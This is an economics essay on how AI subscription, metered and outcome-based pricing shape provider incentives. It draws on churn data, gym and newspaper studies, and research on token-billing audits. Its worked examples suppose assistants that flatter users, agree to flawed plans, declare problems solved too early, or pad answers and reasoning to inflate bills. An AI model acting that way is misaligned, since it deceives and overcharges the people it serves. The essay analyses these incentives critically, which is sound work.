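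In one model, a free platform competes with a paid one that has equally good content. If the content is good enough, the paid platform wins half of the users who dislike addictive design, and its presence makes the free platform less addictive. For example, if 20% of people like addictive design, the paid platform gets 40% of the market and the free one gets 60%. The paid platform does worse when people want to be where most other people are, as they often do on social media.

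Bhargava assumes that the paid platform has no addictive features, rather than deriving this from its incentives. Yet some users in the model would pay more for a platform with such features, so a paid platform that could choose its own design might add them and charge those users more.

The assumption also affects Bhargava's proposal to tax all platforms on the hours people spend on them and return the money to users as vouchers for subscriptions. If paid platforms can be addictive too, the vouchers might subsidize the kind of design the tax discourages.

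Flattery could similarly tempt a company that charges users, if it makes an assistant seem more valuable than it is. Suppose two versions of an assistant cost the same to run. The candid version is worth $30 a month to the user but feels worth only $25, perhaps because hearing about one's mistakes is unpleasant. The flattering version is worth $22 but feels worth $28.

A company that charges as much as users will pay picks the flattering version, which brings in $3 more a month. The user pays $28 for something worth $22 and loses $6. With the candid version, the user would have paid $25 for something worth $30 and gained $5.

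This example has no advertiser, and the fee doesn't rise with use. The company flatters its users because they pay for what they think the assistant is worth. The optimistic result about subscriptions therefore depends on users recognizing a flaw as a flaw. Their judgment doesn't have to be perfect, since Ichihashi and Kim's paid platforms avoid addictive features even when users underestimate them. But if users mistake a flaw for a benefit, a company that charges them has a reason to add more of it.

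Competition wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose each version costs $10 a month to run and rivals have cut their prices to $10. The flattering version still seems like the better deal by $3. To win these users, a candid rival would have to charge less than $7 and lose money on each one.

Users with better judgment might make the candid assistant more profitable than the flattering one. Suppose that some people recognize what both versions are worth, and that the company must sell one version to everyone at one price. The candid assistant at $25 would attract everybody, while the flattering one at $28 would attract only the people who overvalue it. With the same running cost of $10 per user, the candid version would earn more if at least about 17% of users judged the versions correctly.

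But an assistant can adapt to each user, so the company could flatter people who like flattery and be candid with those who don't. The platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model similarly shows ads to naive users and sells subscriptions to sophisticated ones. If the company treated users differently in this way, discerning users' preference for candor would no longer protect everyone else from flattery.

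People may also learn from bad experiences. In one extension of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, naive users gradually become more sophisticated after disappointing purchases, which reduces the harm from ads without removing it. A subscriber who loses money on a business plan that an assistant praised might likewise decide that the assistant isn't worth $28. But the subscriber would have to connect the loss with the advice, which is hard if the business takes two years to fail, and subscribers who have forgotten about the fee aren't considering whether the assistant is worth it.

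## Whether a subscriber who uses more is worth more

In most of the economic models, people either pay once or never cancel. Real subscribers can leave every month, so their value to a company depends on how long they stay as well as what they pay. Every answer also costs the company money, so a subscriber who uses an assistant more is worth more only if the extra use keeps them paying long enough to cover the cost of the extra computing.

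### Lifetime value under a flat fee

Lifetime value is the total profit a company expects from a customer before that customer leaves. Let *p* be the monthly price, *u* the amount a subscriber uses the assistant each month, and *k* the inference cost per unit of use. The company earns *p − ku* a month from that subscriber. Let *c(u)* be monthly churn, the chance that the subscriber cancels in a given month, which may depend on use.

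If 8% of subscribers cancel each month, 100% of them pay in the first month, 92% in the second, 92% of those in the third, and so on. These shares add up to 12.5, which is 1 divided by 0.08, so the average subscriber pays for 12.5 months. Multiplying the monthly profit by the average stay gives the lifetime value:

V = (p − ku) / c(u)

The formula leaves out interest and the cost of winning the customer, and it assumes that churn is the same in every month.

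Extra use reduces the monthly profit, but it may also reduce churn. Lifetime value rises only if churn falls by a larger percentage than the profit does. For a small increase in use, the condition is

−c′(u) / c(u) > k / (p − ku)

where the left side is the proportional fall in churn from one more unit of use and the right side is the proportional fall in monthly profit.

In a hypothetical example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $5 in inference, and monthly churn is 8%, so V is $15 divided by 0.08, or $187.50. If heavier use raises the cost to $6, the monthly profit falls by a fifteenth, to $14, and churn must fall by more than a fifteenth, to below about 7.5%, for the company to gain. If subscribers instead like the product more without using it more, and churn falls to 7%, V rises to about $214.

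| Illustrative subscriber at $20 a month | Inference cost | Monthly churn | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | 8% | $187.50 |
| Uses more, no happier | $6 | 8% | $175 |
| Uses more and likes it more | $6 | 7% | $200 |
| Uses the same and likes it more | $5 | 7% | $214 |
| Gets quicker answers and likes it more | $4 | 7% | $229 |
| Never opens the app | $0 | 8% | $250 |
| Very heavy user | $25 | 8% | −$62.50 |
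| Very heavy user who likes it more | $25 | 7% | −$71 |

Turley's claim that OpenAI gains nothing from long sessions holds up fairly well here, because the company does better with a subscriber who gets a good answer in one message than with an equally satisfied subscriber who needs three.

Inference cost gives a company a reason to discourage long sessions but not flattery, because a flattering answer doesn't have to be longer than a candid one. Even an added 30-token compliment costs only about 0.06 cents at the $20 per million tokens that developers pay for Opus 5.5. Whether flattery lowers churn is a separate question.

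The condition is also harder to meet when the profit is small. If the subscriber already costs $15 a month to serve, another dollar of computing takes a fifth of the profit, and churn has to fall from 8% to 6.4% to make up for it.

A company could easily overestimate how much extra use reduces cancellations. Heavy users may cancel less often because they have more work for an assistant to do, and a notification that gets a light user to send more messages doesn't give that person more work. To measure *c(u)* properly, a company would have to raise use in one random group and then track renewals for several months. The best outside evidence on churn comes from card payments and receipts, which show who pays but not how much they use the assistant.

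### How long AI subscribers stay

This matters most to OpenAI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) reports that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of the company's revenue at the start of 2026, down from 75% in 2024.

Egan and colleagues used US credit and debit card payments up to April 2026 to measure how long people keep paying for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok. The data cover 174 million consumers, but the main analysis counts only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which leaves 82 million (Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). Depending on the company, between 20% and 45% of paying customers were still paying a year later. If customers left at a steady rate, monthly churn was roughly 6% to 13%, so the 8% in the example is realistic.

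A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), puts one-year retention of paying subscribers at about 45% for OpenAI, 33% for xAI, 30% for Anthropic and 25% for Google. Netflix and Spotify retain close to 70%. The report's lowest AI figure, 25%, doesn't match the paper's 20%, so the breakdown by company is approximate.

Subscribers don't cancel at a steady rate, though. OpenAI loses 23% of new subscribers after one month, and later losses work out at about 5% a month. At that later rate, and with the $15 monthly profit from the example, each additional newcomer who stays past the first month is worth about $300. Newcomers choose whether to stay based on a few weeks' use, which is long enough to notice whether an assistant is pleasant and quick but often too short to find out whether its advice was any good.

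Data from emailed receipts suggest that most subscribers stay for at least six months. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows a panel of Americans who had a ChatGPT subscription on December 31, 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT still had it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude. a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025*, a venture capital firm's review that draws on Yipit data, gives one-year retention rates of 68% for ChatGPT and 57% for Gemini. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* gives an older six-month rate of 71% for ChatGPT Plus.

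| Data | Service | Subscribers kept | Implied monthly churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, via 凤凰网 | ChatGPT | 45% after a year | 6.4% |
| Card payments, via 凤凰网 | Claude | 30% after a year | 9.5% |
| Card payments, via 凤凰网 | Gemini | 25% after a year | 10.9% |
| Receipts, via a16z | ChatGPT | 68% after a year | 3.2% |
| Receipts, via a16z | Gemini | 57% after a year | 4.6% |
| Receipts, YipitData | ChatGPT, no Claude subscription at the start | 80.4% after six months | 3.6% |
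| Receipts, YipitData | ChatGPT, with a Claude subscription at the start | 72.5% after six months | 5.2% |

Both methods have biases. YipitData's panel includes people who subscribed long before December and were therefore already past the first month, when the risk of cancellation is high. YipitData also treats some subscriptions as active for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation, and warns that this can make retention look higher. Card data may understate retention, since customers who seem to have left may be paying through another channel or may come back later.

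Estimates of a subscriber's lifetime value depend heavily on the churn data used. At a monthly profit of $15, a ChatGPT subscriber is worth about $233 using the churn rate in the card data, and about twice that using a16z's figure. With either figure, extra use makes a subscriber worth more only if it reduces churn by a larger percentage than it reduces profit. If inference cost rises from $5 to $6 a month, profit falls by a fifteenth, so churn has to fall by a fifteenth to offset it, whether churn starts at 3% or 10%.

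OpenAI seems to have been worried about cancellations. In April 2026 The Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the company had missed targets for sales and new users and that its "subscriber defection rate remains a challenge," as Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026) put it. OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait," according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026). Altman and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, also dismissed it as "ridiculous," but the statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* was about their agreement on buying computing power and didn't address cancellations.

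The pressure to maximize engagement depends more on why people cancel than on how many do. According to 凤凰网, Egan and colleagues found that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the rate at which people switched to it from a rival or resubscribed rose by about 25% that month and 23% the next. This is good evidence that subscribers respond to how capable a model is, as people who trust subscriptions to relieve that pressure would expect.

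However, Egan and colleagues also found that consumers increasingly see the services as close substitutes and have much weaker preferences for a particular company than for AI in general. If two assistants are about equally capable, a small difference in how pleasant they are to talk to could decide which one a person keeps, though card payments can't show how often that happens.

### Subscribers who cost more than they pay

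The research firm SemiAnalysis tested how much computing a subscription can buy by running long coding and agent tasks until it hit the weekly limits. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that a fully used $200 ChatGPT plan provided as much computing as $14,000 would buy through the API. The headline of TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) presents that figure as OpenAI's cost, but it is a list price and includes whatever profit OpenAI makes on API sales. Still, OpenAI probably loses money on its heaviest users, because to break even on a fully used plan, its real cost would have to be no more than about 1.4% of the list price. The test doesn't show how many subscribers come near the limits.

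A loss-making subscriber reverses the company's incentives. In the example, a person who costs $25 a month and pays $20 is worth minus $62.50, and persuading them to stay longer increases the loss. A company that considered only subscription profit would want this person to use less, move to a more expensive plan or leave, and would not want to flatter them.

Flat fees are under growing pressure. The investment analyst Yumei Dou told Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, that competition holds prices down "while usage per customer is surging." Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10% price increase would cut the number of paying users by about 46%, according to 凤凰网. Companies have therefore relied on usage limits, which cap *u*.

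OpenAI removed a five-hour limit for Plus subscribers on its Work and Codex tools in the summer of 2026 and brought it back in late August. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, collects users' complaints about limits that kept changing. Several compared the resets to a Skinner box, the cage in which psychologists rewarded animals for pressing a lever. They felt that the limits trained them to sit down at the keyboard whenever their allowance refilled.

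There's no evidence that OpenAI intended this, and a short window also spreads demand more evenly across its servers. But the complaint is right about the side effect. When use is capped every five hours, a subscriber gets more for the same fee by coming back several times a day than by working in one long session, so a limit designed to save computing can make sessions shorter and visits more frequent.

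Limits can also raise churn. In The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026), posted the week before, developers described using up their allowance in an hour, cancelling Claude or the coding tool Cursor, and switching to OpenAI's Codex or the Chinese model DeepSeek. These are self-selected complaints from an online forum, so they are weak evidence about subscribers in general. On a narrow reading of the formula, the company may be better off without these people, but it could still lose out if they would have upgraded to a $200 plan or recommended the tool at work.

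### Subscribers who pay and don't use

Among subscribers in the table with the same churn rate, the one who never opens the app is the most profitable. Sellers of other subscriptions have long made money from people who don't use what they pay for, and two studies indicate roughly how much.

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier used records from three New England health clubs to compare what 7,752 members paid with how often they visited over about three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass cost $100. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. The average member paid the club roughly $1,400 and could have saved about $600 of it.

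Members didn't plan to waste this money. Users predicted they would go 9.5 times a month, more than twice the actual number. On average, members also let 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their membership, although they could cancel just by writing a note or telling the front desk.

People on monthly contracts were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed to a year at the start. This is odd because monthly members paid extra for the freedom to quit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is overconfidence, with people overestimating how much they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel if they don't. This mistake affected how long members stayed because monthly contracts renewed automatically, while annual ones expired.

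In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) measured forgetfulness across ten large US services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, which their data agreement doesn't allow them to name. They looked at what happens when a subscriber's bank card changes because the old one expired or was lost. Subscribers who do nothing usually keep paying until their card changes, and then the payments usually stop. If people were actively choosing to stay every month, a new card should make little difference to whether they stayed.

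The share of original subscribers who remained fell by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by 8 points a month around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and gas, which people don't buy by subscription, fully recovered on the new card, so people probably hadn't just moved their spending to another card.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how long subscribers would stay if they reconsidered their subscriptions every month. In their main model, a subscriber makes an active decision in only 18% of months on average. This inattention raises sellers' revenue by an average of 87%, ranging from 14% to 230% across services. At the service that gained most, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months and would have lasted 3.9 with full attention. In a second model, subscribers are attentive but find cancelling a nuisance, and the average increase is 120%. The researchers can't tell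 from the data which explanation is right, but they suspect that inattention matters more.

They hold the number of sign-ups fixed, so the effects would be smaller if people who know they are forgetful avoid subscribing. They also assume that anyone who leaves never returns, but about 20% of those who stopped for at least two months came back within the 25 months of data. The result still counts against the claim that people keep paying only for products they like. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, Strulov-Shlain writes that much of sellers' revenue comes from customers who would "actually rather not be their consumers."

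AI subscriptions may depend less on people forgetting to cancel than these ten services do. More than half of OpenAI's subscribers in the card data left within a year, and nearly a quarter left after the first month, so many were clearly paying attention. Einav and colleagues also left out services with an average subscription of less than six months, so the subscribers in their sample could be staying unusually long.

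But where forgetful subscribers exist, they change the shape of *c(u)*. Churn may be low among people who have forgotten the subscription, higher among those who use it just often enough to wonder whether it is worth the fee, and low again among regular users. An email urging a dormant subscriber to try a new feature could then remind that person to cancel. A company that charges a flat fee therefore has no general reason to increase engagement. It may want some subscribers to form a habit of using the product, others to use it less, and a few to keep forgetting about it.

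### What a free user is worth

The lifetime value of a subscriber also helps to show when a free user is worth serving. Let *m* be the monthly cost of serving a free user, *a* the advertising income, *s* the value of the data the user supplies, and *q* the chance that the user subscribes that month. Serving the user is worthwhile if

a + s + qV > m

Suppose that a free user costs 50 cents a month, sees no ads and supplies no useful data. At the example's lifetime value of $187.50 per subscriber, the company comes out ahead if more than one free user in 375 subscribes each month. Here too, the company gains if people like the assistant more without using it more, because some of them will be more willing to pay. Extra use by a free user loses the company money unless it makes the user more likely to subscribe, more valuable to advertisers or more useful as a source of data.

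Usage limits can turn heavy free users into subscribers. In June 2026, free users of ChatGPT could send ten messages every five hours before it switched them to a weaker model. One of them told Michigan Public (2026), "You're stuck in the middle of something and then you couldn't continue." She now pays for both ChatGPT and Claude. A company that sells upgrades this way wants free users to be absorbed enough to reach the limit, even though each free message costs it money.

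Ads can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues assume that a free user subscribes after enough good experiences with ad-free answers, and that someone who has seen a lot of ads needs fewer such experiences. The ads earn money and make the paid plan more attractive, but too many will drive people away altogether.

The data users provide are the hardest part of their value to price. Egan and colleagues point out that AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data, which makes consumers' conversations more important for improving the models. So a user who never subscribes may still be worth keeping.

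Subscribers to ChatGPT Go pay a fee but also see ads, as free users do. Their monthly value to OpenAI is *p + a − ku*, where *a*, the ad revenue, grows with use. If an extra message brings in more from ads than it costs to answer, OpenAI profits from longer sessions even though the fee is flat. Go subscribers could soon make up most of its paying customers. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026), OpenAI expected Plus to shrink from 44 million subscribers in 2025 to about 9 million in 2026, and Go to grow from 3 million to 112 million.

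## What changes when customers pay by use or an employer pays

Charging by use gives a seller a financial reason to want long sessions, which a flat fee removes. Usage-based pricing already supplies most of Anthropic's revenue, and in 2026 it spread to coding assistants that used to charge flat fees. Many customers who pay this way are employers, so the people using the assistant may never see the bill.

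### What a longer answer earns

Under usage-based pricing, the seller's profit is its margin per token times the number of tokens it sells. Suppose a reply grows from 500 to 700 tokens because the assistant restates the question and adds a summary. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million tokens, the charge for output rises 40%, from 1 cent to 1.4 cents, for the same answer. A business that gets a million such replies a day would pay $14,000 instead of $10,000. If the seller spends half the price on computing, its daily profit rises from $5,000 to $7,000.

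The formula for lifetime value changes too. If *r* is the price per unit of use, it becomes

V = (r − k)u / c(u)

Under a flat fee, extra use earns the seller more only if it makes customers stay longer, but when customers pay by use, it earns more unless it drives enough of them away. If customers use 40% more, each is worth more to the seller as long as monthly churn rises by less than 40%, such as from 5% to anything below 7%.

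Extra steps can cost much more than extra words. Coding assistants increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, rereads whole files and the session's history at every exchange. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model reads a total of 55,000 tokens during a 10-step task and 120,000 during a 15-step one. Sellers often charge less for text that the model has recently read, which reduces the effect. Customers pay as much for failed attempts as for successful ones.

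When customers pay by use, a provider earns little directly from flattery, since a compliment is only a few tokens long. It could earn far more when its agent agrees to a bad plan. If the agent builds a flawed design without objecting, the customer may later pay for it to rebuild the design.

### What holds bills down

Customers can switch to a cheaper model or buy less. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, so a 1% price rise reduces purchases by slightly more than 1%. Suppose padding responses with extra tokens raises the cost of a finished task by 40%, and customers respond as they would to a price rise. With an elasticity of exactly one, they buy about 29% fewer tasks, so the seller sells the same number of tokens as before and earns nothing extra from the padding.

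But customers may not notice padded answers as readily as a higher list price. Demirer and colleagues also found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, so many may not know what the same task would cost elsewhere. In a later version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

A careful buyer compares models by their cost per finished task. A model priced at $20 per million tokens that uses 100,000 tokens on a task costs $2, while one at half the price that uses 300,000 costs $3. *GitHub Copilot Moves to Usage-Based Billing in 2026* (Alex Chen, 2026) reports that some teams already send easier tasks to cheaper models and store prompts for reuse. Others have replaced the software that feeds instructions and files to the model. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin,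 2026) reports that open-source versions of this software cut coding bills by 97% in the best case.

Scarce computing capacity also limits the gain from padding. If a seller's servers are full, 200 unnecessary tokens for one customer displace 200 that another would have bought at the same price. This limit weakens when the seller has spare servers. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software code, faced such a shortage in April 2026. GitHub (2026) explained in *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing* that it had stopped selling some business plans for its coding assistant, Copilot, to protect reliability and performance. New individual sign-ups were still closed when metering began on June 1, according to GitHub.

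### What customers can't check

The seller runs the model, counts the tokens and writes the bill. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show that the seller could overcharge without changing the answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge for that word.

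Publishing the probability that the model gave to each possible token would expose the most implausible ways of splitting the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the longest plausible split is then computationally hard, but they built a shortcut that finds profitable ones. They propose charging by the character, because "Damascus" has eight letters however the seller splits it. That would remove the reward for miscounting tokens but not the reward for long answers, which also have more characters.

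Charges for hidden reasoning are harder to check. Many models work through a problem in text before answering, and sellers charge for that text but show customers only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a single request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. The paper proposes an audit that estimates how much reasoning a question and its answer should have required, then compares the estimate with the bill.

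Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, defeated this audit and two others in simulations. In one of the others, the seller submits its reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens, and software checks whether the blocks make sense and relate to the answer. A seller could raise a $100 bill to about $1,569 by submitting its real reasoning many times over. Rejecting exact copies helped, but adding a few stray tokens to each copy could still inflate the count by 687%. Hoque and colleagues argue that these audits fail because they rely on evidence from the seller. They recommend secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or a third party that reruns requests.

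A seller can also count tokens honestly but make the model write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of doing this on four open models, including hidden instructions and extra training. Each made answers at least ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The largest increase was 720-fold. Since the researchers capped answers at 4,096 tokens, the normal answers in that case must have averaged fewer than six tokens. We therefore can't infer much from these multiples about requests that already need a long reply.

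A hidden instruction to explain more fully raised average accuracy from 77.9% to 79.8%. Even the company that writes such an instruction can find it hard to tell padding from thoroughness.

These experiments show what a dishonest seller could do. There is less evidence about what sellers actually do, and it comes from resellers, which offer other companies' models through their own APIs. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, bought access to GPT-4o from ten resellers. Eight charged what their published prices implied, one charged 7.6% more and one charged 62.8% more. One of those eight still billed for 82% more output tokens than OpenAI did on the same prompts. OpenAI's own charges matched its prices exactly, but the test didn't cover charges for hidden reasoning, which are the hardest to verify, because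 GPT-4o has none.

Chen and colleagues tested 15 resellers of GPT models for padding by sending each question twice, once with a request for more detail. A normal service should then write much more, while one that already pads its answers should add less. The researchers flagged seven resellers but say this doesn't prove deliberate manipulation. Six of the seven only just reached the threshold. All seven were selling newer GPT models, while all four sellers of the older GPT-4o mini passed. The researchers had set the threshold using open models, so newer GPT models may just respond differently to the request. Neither study found a leading AI developer inflating its bills.

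### From flat fees to meters

Copilot used to count requests, regardless of what each one cost to answer. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that an agent that used more tokens on a single request therefore reduced GitHub's margin. A rival, Windsurf, had abandoned a similar system a month earlier. GitHub said a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same, which was "no longer sustainable."

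Copilot Pro still costs $10 a month, but since June 2026 that has included $10 of credits, which users spend at each model's API price. Subscribers who run out can no longer continue on a cheaper model for free, so they have to stop or pay for more. GitHub's incentives therefore change once a subscriber has used up the credits. Until then, extra tokens cost it money and bring in no further fee, but afterwards it can earn a margin on each one.

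The seller also controls settings that affect the bill. In August, GitHub announced a new default effort level, "Balanced," for Copilot's code reviews. A change like this can raise or lower costs for every customer who keeps the default.

Some heavy users reported paying an extra $150 to $250 a month, according to Alex Chen. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), a collection of complaints from online forums, includes one from a subscriber who paid the coding tool Cursor $200 a month and said that one small task had used about 21% of the monthly quota. These are some of the unhappiest customers, so their bills aren't typical. In *GitHub Copilot's metered billing*, a developer facing about €600 a month in extra charges still defended the change, calling the old flat price a subsidy from Microsoft and arguing that the new pricing would make people reconsider how they used AI.

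Even a flat-fee plan can depend on a meter that customers can't inspect. In November, OpenAI told users of its coding tool Codex that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests. Users would now reach their limits sooner for the same price, but OpenAI gave no figures, according to Gupta (2026) in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*.

Rojas reports that the average Claude Code bill at large companies rose from $6 to $13 per developer per day within months, as sessions grew longer and more automated. The increase could reflect the seller's incentive to sell more tokens, or developers giving the tool more work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of finished tasks as well as the daily bill.

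### Payment for results

Charging for results removes the financial incentive to prolong conversations. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, charges businesses $0.99 each time its AI agent, Fin, resolves a customer's problem, and at most once per conversation. Intercom's co-founder Des Traynor said in Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026) that "we're charging when we did the work properly." In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an interview about the same policy, Intercom said that the pricing focused the entire company on resolution rates, but conceded that businesses find the bills harder to predict.

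Deciding when a problem has been solved is difficult. Under Fin's terms, a resolution counts if the customer says the answer helped, but also if the customer leaves without asking for more help, so someone who gives up in frustration can count as a success.

Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations. It solves 500 problems, 200 people give up, and 300 ask for a human. Intercom can charge $693 for 700 resolutions, including $198 for the 200 people who gave up without being helped. If a new version makes another 50 people give up instead of asking for a human, Intercom earns an extra $49.50, the same as it would earn by solving 50 more problems. Confidently telling people "that should fix it" could have this effect. This kind of contract can therefore reward an assistant for declaring success too early, unlike metering, which rewards it for continuing to talk.

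My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* objects that Intercom's own model decides what counts as a paid outcome, though My AskAI sells a competing product. Intercom also charges for some transfers to a human, if the business has set up a procedure that ends that way. On phone calls, however, it doesn't charge when the caller asks for a person. Intercom also has a financial incentive to have Fin approve sales leads, because it charges $9.99 when Fin decides a potential buyer meets the business's criteria and only $0.99 when Fin decides the person doesn't.

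A business can protect itself by checking how many "resolved" customers return with the same problem and refusing to pay for those cases. This works for a lost password, but less well for advice whose quality becomes clear only months later.

### When the employer is the customer

The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that American firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. The managers who approve this spending may care little about whether an assistant is pleasant. They may care about its accuracy, but they could also judge it by its cost, what employees say about it, or seat utilization, the share of paid accounts that employees use.

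Charging employers for each employee's account brings back the pressure for repeat visits. Copilot's basic business plan costs $19 a month per employee, so a manager who finds 400 of 1,000 accounts idle can save $7,600 a month by cancelling them. Consumers may forget a subscription for months, but an administrator can look up idle accounts before renewing a contract. The seller therefore has a reason to get every employee to open the assistant now and then, whether or not it helps.

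Much of the advice and software for purchasers concerns spending. When GitHub announced metering, Gartner's *GitHub Ends the Era of Subsidized AI Coding for All Customers* (2026) advised software managers to set up spending controls and usage tracking immediately. GitHub lets administrators set budgets for the whole company, a department or one person. These examples come from a change in billing, so their focus on cost doesn't show that purchasers ignore accuracy.

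Employees have less reason to economize when their employer pays. In *Angry devs vow to flee GitHub Copilot as metered billing takes hold*, a forum thread started by jay_kyburz (2026), one developer had used more than half of the month's allowance in a day but wasn't especially bothered, because "my employer is the one paying for Copilot & wants us all using it." The same developer thought the tool was poor. An individual subscriber with that opinion might have cancelled, but in this case the decision was the employer's.

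Buyers can most easily reward accuracy when the work has a clear test, such as whether code runs or whether a customer complains again about the same problem. A strategy memo has no such test, and if a company instead asks its staff whether they like the assistant, they may favor one that praises their drafts. Senior managers also use assistants and may enjoy agreement as much as their staff do.

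Employers who want blunt assistants may still get models shaped by consumers' tastes, because AI companies often sell the same models to both groups and generally don't train on business customers' data. If training on consumers' ratings makes a model flatter its users, it can flatter employees too unless the company trains or instructs the business version differently. Researchers could test whether workplace assistants are less sycophantic by giving the consumer and business versions of the same assistant identical flawed plans and comparing how often each one objects.

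## What subscription media and apps show

AI subscriptions are only a few years old, but newspapers, streaming services and app makers have charged monthly fees for much longer. Several have published what they measured and what kept people paying. Charging a fee made many of them care less about how much people used the product in one sitting, but a lot about how often people came back.

### What keeps newspaper subscribers

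The Medill Spiegel Research Center at Northwestern University matched newspaper subscribers' clicks with their payment records. According to America's Newspapers' *2020 Mega-Conference* (2020), the center looked at regularity (the number of days a month someone read anything), the pages they viewed on each of those days, the time they spent per article, and the variety of subjects they read about.

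The center's first study, which covered the Chicago Tribune, the San Francisco Chronicle and the Indianapolis Star, found that a regular reading habit mattered most in keeping subscribers. Reading local stories unavailable elsewhere also helped, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Medill Study Identifies ‘Paradigm Shift’ in How Local News Serves Readers* (2019). A follow-up at 12 small outlets in Ohio and Indiana had similar results. Page views and depth of reading did little to keep subscribers in either study, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Medill’s Small-Markets Study Reinforces Importance of Creating Reader Habit* (2019).

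By 2023 the center had data from 106 outlets. Among people who visited equally often, those who viewed more pages or spent longer on the site could be more likely to cancel. Edward Malthouse, the center's research director, said in the Medill Local News Initiative's *Are news outlets using the wrong metrics to assess sites’ success?* (2023) that he didn't believe this finding at first. In the initiative's *Reading Frequency Outweighs Page Views and Intensity* (2022), he judged that getting people to read a Midwestern business weekly more often was ten times as important as getting them to read more articles.

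If AI subscribers behave like newspaper subscribers, someone who asks an assistant one question every morning is more likely to keep subscribing than someone who uses it for a whole weekend and then stops. This fits the critics' view that subscriptions lead companies to seek return visits instead of long sessions.

But these are correlations, and daily readers may simply care more about the news or have more free time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, in which researchers compared the true effects of ads with estimates from ordinary usage data. The estimates were often wrong, and sometimes showed a harmful effect as beneficial or the reverse. So a publisher can't tell from Medill's data whether getting an occasional reader to visit daily would stop that reader from cancelling.

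Publishers still have reason to encourage subscribers to read regularly. Advisers quoted by Medill recommend daily newsletters and a series of welcome messages for new subscribers. *In Search for an Audience-Supported Business Model for Local Newspapers* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studied three local news sites and found that people who received certain newsletters cancelled less often. An AI assistant that sends a morning briefing uses much the same method.

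### Whether paywalls improved the news

Medill's findings partly support the view that subscriptions reward quality. Subscribers who read a paper's own local reporting tended to stay, while those who read stories available everywhere did not. Malthouse described the second group as asking, "Well, why am I paying for this?"

Some evidence points the other way. In *The Role of Syndicated Content in Retaining Digital Newspaper Subscribers*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) followed 111,449 digital subscribers at one US local news site and 3,994 at another. They found that Associated Press stories, which many papers carry, could help less engaged subscribers form a reading habit. So the cheapest way to bring light readers back may not be the reporting that makes the paper worth paying for.

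*The Unintended Consequences Of Paywalls* describes a University of Michigan study of 17 regional newspapers that introduced paywalls between 2006 and 2022. Local coverage fell by 5.1% on average after a paywall went up, though it should have risen if subscribers reward local reporting. The researchers thought papers were turning to subjects with wider appeal. Entertainment, lifestyle, sports and human-interest stories also fell overall, by 2.2%, but in large cities with growing young populations they rose by 3.5% while local coverage dropped by 19.1%.

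Newspapers were also losing staff in these years, and local reporting takes a lot of staff, so the paywall may be only partly to blame. Even so, the study casts some doubt on the claim that better quality brings in more subscription revenue. Newspapers may have misjudged what subscribers wanted, or known but been unable to afford it.

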